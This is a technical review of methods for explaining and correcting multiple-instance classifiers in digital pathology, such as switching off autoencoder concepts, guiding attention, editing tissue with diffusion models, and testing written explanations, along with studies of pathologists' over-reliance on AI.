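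### Tissue folds with the correlation reversed

In a 2026 test of the second kind, Kim and colleagues trained a tumour classifier on data in which tissue folds were associated with normal samples, then tested it on data in which folds were associated with tumours. Its sensitivity, the share of tumours it recognised, was 0.990 on validation data with the original association and 0.612 on the reversed data.

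To find the concepts for folds, the researchers labelled 1,000 folded and 1,000 clean patches and fitted a classifier that used as few concepts as possible. They kept five concepts after checking with the image generator that each one made folds appear or disappear. At test time they set these to zero, rebuilt the patch vectors and ran the original classifier without retraining it. Average sensitivity over ten splits of the data rose to 0.950.

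This is far better evidence than ProtoMIL's before-and-after comparison, because a model that uses the shortcut does badly on the test data. But sensitivity alone can overstate how well the method works. A classifier that looked only at folds, calling folded tissue normal and everything else tumour, would miss every tumour in the reversed data. With the fold concepts set to zero, it would call every sample a tumour, and its sensitivity would rise to 1 although it had learned nothing about cancer. The real classifier had learned something, since it caught 61 per cent of the folded tumours. How much of its recovery is genuine depends on how it classifies clean normal tissue, and Kim and colleagues don't report specificity for this test.

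Retraining has an advantage here because, if the fold concepts are zero throughout training, the classifier can't use the absence of a fold to recognise tumours and has to rely on other features. Neither team combined ProtoMIL's retraining with a reversed test set.

### Cues that survive removal

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, explain why deleting a concept may not be enough. A model that relied heavily on the concept may perform badly without it, though retraining can repair this. The remaining concepts may also carry part of the same signal. Ordinary retraining can make this second problem worse by teaching the model to reconstruct the signal from those concepts, because it still predicts the label in the training data.

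Enouen and Galhotra use the unwanted concept's activations to weight the training images so that the concept and the label become statistically independent. Suppose half the slides show cancer, and ink appears on 90 per cent of the normal slides and 10 per cent of the cancer slides. Inked normal slides make up 45 per cent of the data but would make up 25 per cent if ink and diagnosis were unrelated, so each gets a weight of 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56. Inked cancer slides make up 5 per cent and each get a weight of 5. With these weights, ink no longer helps a model predict the label during training, whichever concept carries it. Enouen and Galhotra also alter some training images to weaken the link further. On image collections with known shortcuts, such as birds whose background predicts their species, the method raised accuracy in the worst-performing subgroup by up to 26 per cent over the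 original model. Nobody appears to have tried it on ProtoMIL.

All of this assumes that one of the learned concepts represents the cue. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) warns that this isn't guaranteed, and that an unwanted behaviour is hard to penalise if the autoencoder never learned the feature behind it. This risk applies to ProtoMIL's 74 concepts. ProtoMIL's developers found them robust to differences in staining, which is reassuring if the activations don't change with the stain. But if the stain shifts many activations slightly, the classifier could still learn which hospital a slide came from, and there would be no "hospital" concept to switch off.

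### Choosing the concepts automatically

Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, addressed diffuse cues of this kind, using a classifier in place of the pathologist's inspection. Their data were small round samples of prostate cancer tissue, prepared and scanned under six protocols. They trained an autoencoder with 3,840 features on two of the protocols, and a linear classifier to tell the two apart. They then set to zero the features with the largest weights for the second protocol and trained a new model to predict relapse within five years, using only samples from the first protocol. This model averages the features over each sample instead of using attention.

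| Model | AUC on the two known protocols | AUC on four unseen protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Original encoder vectors | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| All autoencoder features | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| 256 features removed | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| 3,500 features removed | 0.692 | 0.622 |

The gains are small and uneven. On samples from unusually thin sections, one of the unseen protocols, every autoencoder model did worse than the original vectors (0.586 at best, against 0.605). The best result on unseen protocols came from removing 91 per cent of all features, which makes it hard to argue that those features were specific to a scanner. A model with 340 inputs may just overfit less than one with 3,840. Removing 3,500 features at random would have shown whether the choice of features mattered, but Witte and colleagues used random removal only for a separate measure of how samples cluster, not for relapse prediction.

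The experiment suggests that differences in slide preparation aren't confined to a few features, as blue ink seems to be. Switching off a few features may therefore work for marks and folds but not for differences in staining.

### Half of the pattern 4 calls survive

*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) includes random removal in its design. Gleason grading classifies prostate cancer into patterns 3 to 5 by the architecture of its glands. The paper's grading network learns from outlines of these patterns, so it isn't a MIL model, but it predicts from 2,048 sparse features much as ProtoMIL does.

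Zafeiriou and colleagues named the features differently. Panels of three pathologists had outlined structures such as cribriform glands, which look like sieves, on 1,015 tissue samples. The researchers continued training the autoencoder so that small sets of features predicted those outlines, and 69 features got names this way. The names are therefore based on how features behave across whole samples. The grading network can still use the remaining 1,979 features, which have no names.

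They then set the named features of one pattern to zero, without retraining, and counted how many areas the network still assigned to that pattern. As a control, they removed 20 random sets of unnamed features, each with as many features as the named set and active equally often.

| Pattern | Named features removed | Change in areas assigned to the pattern | Range for random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
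| 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

The network clearly depends on the named features, but the control could be stricter. The control removed unnamed features that are active equally often, and these may be active mostly in other tissue, where removing them would hardly affect that pattern. Removing random features that respond to the same tumour areas would have tested whether the named structures matter more than other properties of those areas.

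The pattern 4 result is the most relevant to ProtoMIL. Nearly half of the pattern 4 areas kept their label after every feature named for pattern 4 was removed, so the network was also using features that nobody had named. A pathologist who switched off an unwanted concept under similar conditions could believe the model no longer used it when nearly half the effect remained. Removing the features for well-formed glands, which indicate pattern 3, also had the side effect of increasing the amount of tissue the network assigned to pattern 4 by 52 per cent.

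Autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn different features, which is a weakness of all these methods. Zafeiriou and colleagues also tested for this by repeating the naming seven times, including three times with newly trained autoencoders. For five of the six structures, the agreement between the feature maps and the pathologists' outlines changed by less than 0.01 in AUC. For comedonecrosis, dead tissue inside tumour-filled glands, it ranged from 0.719 to 0.860. ProtoMIL's pathologist, by contrast, approved or rejected the individual features of one autoencoder, so a newly trained autoencoder would need a new inspection.

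### Adding a concept to one slide

Concepts can also be strengthened. *SCALE* uses an autoencoder with 12,288 concepts to look for changes to a particular slide that would alter an attention model's prediction. It picks a concept associated with the other class, strengthens it in some of the patches, and uses an image generator to draw the altered tissue. The attention model stays fixed and classifies the new images.

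In tests on 134 slides, the share of patches that had to be altered to change the model's prediction varied greatly. Altering about 6 per cent of the patches in normal colon slides raised the predicted tumour probability almost to 1. For head and neck tumours without human papillomavirus, half of the patches had to be altered before the model predicted infection, and altering all of them raised the probability only to about 0.7. In all nine comparisons, altering the patches with the most attention had at least as much effect as altering random ones, as one would expect from a weighted average.

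Six pathologists who didn't know which method had produced which image judged how realistic the tissue looked, and preferred the images from *SCALE* to the alternatives in 91.7 per cent of comparisons. The shift in the prediction shows that the model responds to the added feature, but a model can respond to a feature that played no part in its original prediction. Finding out which features did play a part requires removing something from the original slide.

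## Pathologists marking heatmaps, editing tissue and testing written explanations

Switching off a concept in ProtoMIL limits which features the classifier can use. Pathologists can also correct a slide model's attention map, change the tissue the model receives, or put an explanation into words and test it.

### Retraining on corrected heatmaps

In the University of Alberta thesis *A Closer Look at Weak Supervision’s Limitations in WSI Recurrence Score Prediction*, Guruprasad (2023) trained CLAM and TransMIL on breast cancer slides to predict whether a commercial gene test would give a high or low risk of recurrence. Many heatmaps were brightest outside the tumour, so Guruprasad introduced an interface for correcting them. A "Flip" button reverses the whole map, so a rescaled attention of 12 per cent becomes 88 per cent. The pathologist can then draw boxes to raise, lower or confirm the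 attention in a region. Correcting a slide took 34 to 52 seconds on average.

Software converts the corrections into a target $z_k$ between 0 and 1 for each patch. Retraining then adds a penalty for the distance between the model's attention scores $\tilde a_k$ and those targets:

$$J = J_{\text{model}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\tilde a_k - z_k)^2 .$$

One pathologist corrected maps for the collection of 727 slides and flipped 84.5 per cent of them.

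Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics-Aware Attention Guidance for Diagnosing Whole Slide Images*, use a similar penalty but get their targets from existing information. For Camelyon16, the targets are the tumour outlines supplied with the slides. For a set of 222 skin slides, software produces them by finding clusters of melanocytes, the cells from which melanoma develops. A second term rewards attention on tissue and penalises attention on empty background. Liu and colleagues tested this guidance on attention MIL and on ScAtNet, a Transformer that processes the slide at several magnifications.

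The table gives AUC on test slides. For Liu and colleagues' models, it shows the best guided version.

| Task | Model | Ordinary training | With attention targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer recurrence risk | CLAM | 0.731 | 0.781 |
| Breast cancer recurrence risk | TransMIL | 0.778 | 0.813 |
| Skin lesions, four classes | Attention MIL | 0.681 | 0.747 |
| Skin lesions, four classes | ScAtNet | 0.795 | 0.820 |
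| Camelyon16 | Attention MIL | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Camelyon16 | ScAtNet | 0.695 | 0.731 |

The gains are consistent, but they don't establish that the models now rely on the marked tissue. An extra penalty can reduce overfitting on small datasets whatever its targets, and neither study included a control model trained on wrong targets, such as outlines taken from another slide. Guruprasad's AUCs also varied by about 0.06 between data splits. Tuning the learning rate for each split during retraining may explain part of the improvement.

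### Whether corrected attention is more faithful

Guruprasad measured agreement with the pathologist by cosine similarity, which rose from 0.810 to 0.861 for CLAM and from 0.769 to 0.866 for TransMIL. This measure is very lenient. CLAM's original maps scored 0.810 even though the pathologist had reversed most of them. If two patches have scores of 0.4 and 0.6, swapping the scores still gives a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the original, because all the numbers are positive. Liu and colleagues compare the guided maps with their targets only visually.

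Better agreement makes a map more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. As with the inked slide, the head may barely respond to the marked tumour but respond strongly to tissue that gets little attention.

Training does limit this, because an attention MIL model can hardly use tissue outside the tumour if the weights there fall almost to zero. The limit is weaker for ScAtNet, because Liu and colleagues applied the diagnostic targets to only half of its attention heads (the parallel sets of attention weights in each layer). They left the other heads unguided so that the model could adapt to errors in the targets, but those heads can still collect evidence from elsewhere. Attention targets also don't stop a model from using the stain of the tumour patches instead of their cells.

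A further problem with the recurrence task is that pathologists can't reliably read this risk from a slide. Guruprasad hid the risk score from the pathologist to avoid bias, so the corrections mostly show where the tumour is, not which tissue distinguishes high risk from low. If the surrounding tissue carries real information about recurrence, the corrections train the model to ignore it. Neither study removed the tumour before and after retraining to test whether the models had come to depend on it more.

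### Changing the tissue inside a patch

Removing whole patches can't show which feature inside them matters. By 2026, several groups were altering the tissue shown within a patch and recording how the multiple-instance model's output changed. They made these edits with diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise.

*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) introduces MoPaDi, a tool that uses the classifier to determine how to change a patch. MoPaDi encodes the patch as a vector, moves the vector in the direction that most increases the logit of another class, and turns the result back into an image. The user chooses the target class and then looks for what changed. The main test used a Transformer-based MIL model that predicts microsatellite instability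 in colorectal cancer with an AUC of 0.73. Moving patches towards instability made the glands less organised and added mucus and immune cells, all known signs of instability.

Many of the edited patches also changed colour, so the researchers separated the effect of the stain from that of the tissue. They made one hybrid image with the original tissue and the new stain, and another with the new tissue and the original stain. If $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the logits of the original and edited patches, and $f_s$ and $f_m$ those of the two hybrids, the stain's share of the change is

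$$\phi_{\text{stain}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(f_s - f_0) + (f_1 - f_m)\big],$$

and the tissue's share is the rest. The median logit rose by 8.9 when patches moved towards instability, with a median of 7.4 from tissue and 1.1 from stain. Žigutytė and colleagues call the split approximate, because the software that transfers the stain may not separate it perfectly from the tissue.

This is good evidence that colour did not cause most of the change in these edits. It doesn't show which tissue feature did, because glands, mucus and immune cells changed together. Classifiers built on three other encoders also responded in the intended direction, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of one model. But all the classifiers learned from the same training slides, so they could be relying on the same shortcut.

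The edited patches were also classified one at a time, as if each were a whole slide. MoPaDi therefore shows what the classifier responds to in a patch, which may differ from what determined the slide's prediction, as with the papillomavirus model.

One of the most useful results came from incomplete edits. Some squamous lung cancer patches edited towards adenocarcinoma kept squamous features that are unusual in adenocarcinoma. Žigutytė and colleagues suggest that the model may rely more on other features, a possibility they could not have inferred from a heatmap of the same patches.

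### Asking for one change

To strengthen a concept, *SCALE* moves all of a patch's concept values towards the average values of the ten patches that activate that concept most. The edit therefore also transfers whatever else those patches share. Changing only the chosen concept would be a cleaner test, but it often produced artefacts or unintended changes in the tissue.

The checks in *SCALE* mostly test whether the edited images look right. Pathologists judged the edited image closer to the requested class than the original was in 58 of 60 assessments. Drawing neighbouring areas in sequence, so that each could be fitted to the last, reduced the visible breaks between them by about 80 per cent. Neither result can show whether the edits also changed the stain or another feature that was meant to stay the same.

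Singhal and Rai (2026), in *CPathOGen*, come closest to changing one thing at a time. Their generator takes a map of where each type of cell should lie and 16 numbers describing nuclei and colour. To test a feature, they change its setting, keep the other settings and the starting noise fixed, and generate a matched pair of images. They use three cell-analysis programs to check whether the requested change appeared. When they varied one nuclear or colour feature over five levels, the measured values usually followed the requested order perfectly. The exception was the solidity of the nuclei, for which the median rank correlation was 0.9 with two programs and 0.5 with the third.

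These measurements confirm that the requested feature changed, but Singhal and Rai don't report how much the other features changed in the same images. The generator may alter a feature even when its setting is held fixed, and Singhal and Rai acknowledge that properties not covered by their settings may change too.

They applied the edits to classifiers that assign breast cancer patches to one of four molecular subtypes. The table gives the share of edits that changed the predicted subtype.

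| Change to the image | ResNet-50 | CTransPath | UNI2-h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stain brightness | 38.6% | 36.7% | 35.1% |
| Rotation | 28.7% | 14.8% | 15.4% |
| Nuclear size | 36.4% | 31.6% | 36.3% |
| Nuclear shape | 40.4% | 30.7% | 34.4% |
| Number of immune cells | 34.7% | 30.4% | 36.2% |
| Mixing of immune and tumour cells | 24.8% | 20.0% | 24.3% |

To summarise such results, Singhal and Rai divide the average response to the four biological changes by the average response to stain and rotation. The ratio was between 1.07 and 1.28, so they conclude that the classifiers are more sensitive to biology. But the ratio is above 1 only because the second average includes rotation. When the biological changes are compared with stain brightness alone, the ratio falls to between 0.79 and 0.92, so changing the brightness altered the predicted probabilities more than the average biological change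 did. The comparison also depends on the size of each change, and there is no natural way to equate a brighter stain with a larger nucleus.

The subtype classifiers label single patches, so they are not MIL models. In the survival models, Singhal and Rai changed one patch in a bag of 16, which moved the predicted probability of five-year survival by 0.02 or less on average. The number of immune cells had the largest effect in every survival model.

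### A written explanation that can fail

A pathologist who studies edited images or heatmaps eventually forms an account of what the model does. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) argues that only this account is an explanation, while a heatmap is a measurement, like a view through a microscope. The paper defines an explanation as a description in ordinary language that predicts the model's output on new samples, so a wrong prediction counts against it.

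Schirris and colleagues tested an attention MIL model that predicts risk in colorectal cancer. Earlier analyses had suggested that aggressive tumour and tumour growing into fat raise the risk score, while well-organised tissue and immune cells lower it. The researchers built a slide viewer that runs the model on any patch the user selects. They placed a patch beside a feature named in the explanation, moved it step by step until it included the feature, and watched how the risk score changed.

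Two of the three predictions failed in the researchers' examples. Including healthy glands raised the risk score, and the researchers often found very high scores for glands elsewhere. Including immune cells also raised the score, although many other areas with immune cells had low scores. Fat among the tumour cells very consistently raised the score, as predicted.

The failures are informative because the explanation sounded medically sensible enough that a pathologist would probably have accepted it. The test uses real tissue, so it avoids the artefacts of an image generator, but it doesn't isolate one feature either. A patch that moves to include a gland on one side loses tissue on the other, and the loss could be what raises the score. The test also scores a single patch rather than the whole slide. Healthy glands may have little effect on the slide's result if the model gives them little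 attention, though Schirris and colleagues warn that they could matter when a slide contains little tumour.

To compare explanations on more patches, the researchers used the language model GPT-4o. It described each patch, then used the description and an explanation to predict whether the risk score would be high or low. The table gives the AUC on all 132 patches and on the 29 with the most extreme scores.

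| Explanation given to GPT-4o | All patches | Extreme scores |
|---|---|---|
| Camels raise the score, cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Immune cells raise the score, tumour lowers it | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Tumour raises the score, immune cells lower it | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Detailed explanation from earlier analyses | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The irrelevant explanation did little better than guessing and the reversed one did worse, so GPT-4o was following the text. But the detailed explanation predicted the scores no better than a single sentence about tumour and immune cells, so the test evidently can't show whether the extra details are right. Schirris and colleagues attribute this partly to reducing the scores to high and low, and they note that GPT-4o reads medical images imperfectly. A low AUC could therefore mean that the explanation is wrong or that GPT-4o misread the patch.

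An explanation can achieve a high AUC by predicting a model's output without naming what the model uses. Schirris and colleagues give the example of a classifier meant to tell cows from camels that has learned to recognise meadows and deserts. The explanation "it recognises the animal" predicts the classifier's output almost perfectly when cows are in meadows and camels are in deserts, but fails for a cow on sand. An explanation of a slide model likewise needs testing on tissue where the named feature occurs without the features that usually accompany it, or they occur without it. The moving patch provides a few such cases, and a generator like CPathOGen could in principle supply many more.

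### Whether explanations improve diagnoses

No study appears to isolate the effect of a MIL model's explanation on pathologists' decisions. The closest is a trial by Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*. Eight pathologists diagnosed 115 biopsies of the larynx with and without help from an attention MIL model, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The model provided a predicted diagnosis, a confidence score and an attention heatmap that they could switch on and off.

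With this help, the pathologists recognised 88.8 per cent of invasive carcinomas, up from 82.7 per cent. In 312 readings of carcinoma slides, they missed the carcinoma 35 times with help and 54 times without it. The model was also wrong in 19 of the 35 misses. These 19 readings involved only six slides, and in five of the readings the same pathologist had found the carcinoma without help. The model reported low confidence on all six slides, but less experienced pathologists still followed some badly wrong predictions.

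So the tool caused some missed carcinomas but prevented more. We can't tell from the trial what the heatmap contributed to either result, because every assisted reading also included the prediction and the confidence score. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues say the map highlights regions that contributed to the prediction, but attention weights don't establish that. A pathologist who saw red over a suspicious area might have taken it as evidence for a diagnosis that the area did not support.

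Suggestions from other kinds of AI can change experts' answers. *iSight* (2026) describes a tool that reads stains marking particular proteins. When pathologists' first answers differed from the tool's on one dataset, they switched to its answer in 34 per cent of cases for the stain's location, 28 per cent for its intensity and 21 per cent for its quantity. Switching doesn't by itself show that the new answer was better, and the experiment did not test explanations.

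*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, included heatmaps. Radiologists consulted them frequently, often before looking at the AI's suggestion. They still made an incorrect diagnosis 72 per cent of the time when the suggestion they consulted was wrong, and errors did not differ significantly between the experimental groups. The study found no sign that heatmaps help radiologists avoid errors when the AI is wrong, though a pilot could easily miss a modest benefit.

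Žigutytė and colleagues describe a formal comparison of their edited images with attention heatmaps as an important next step. To measure misplaced trust, that comparison would need enough slides on which the model is wrong and a group that sees only the prediction.
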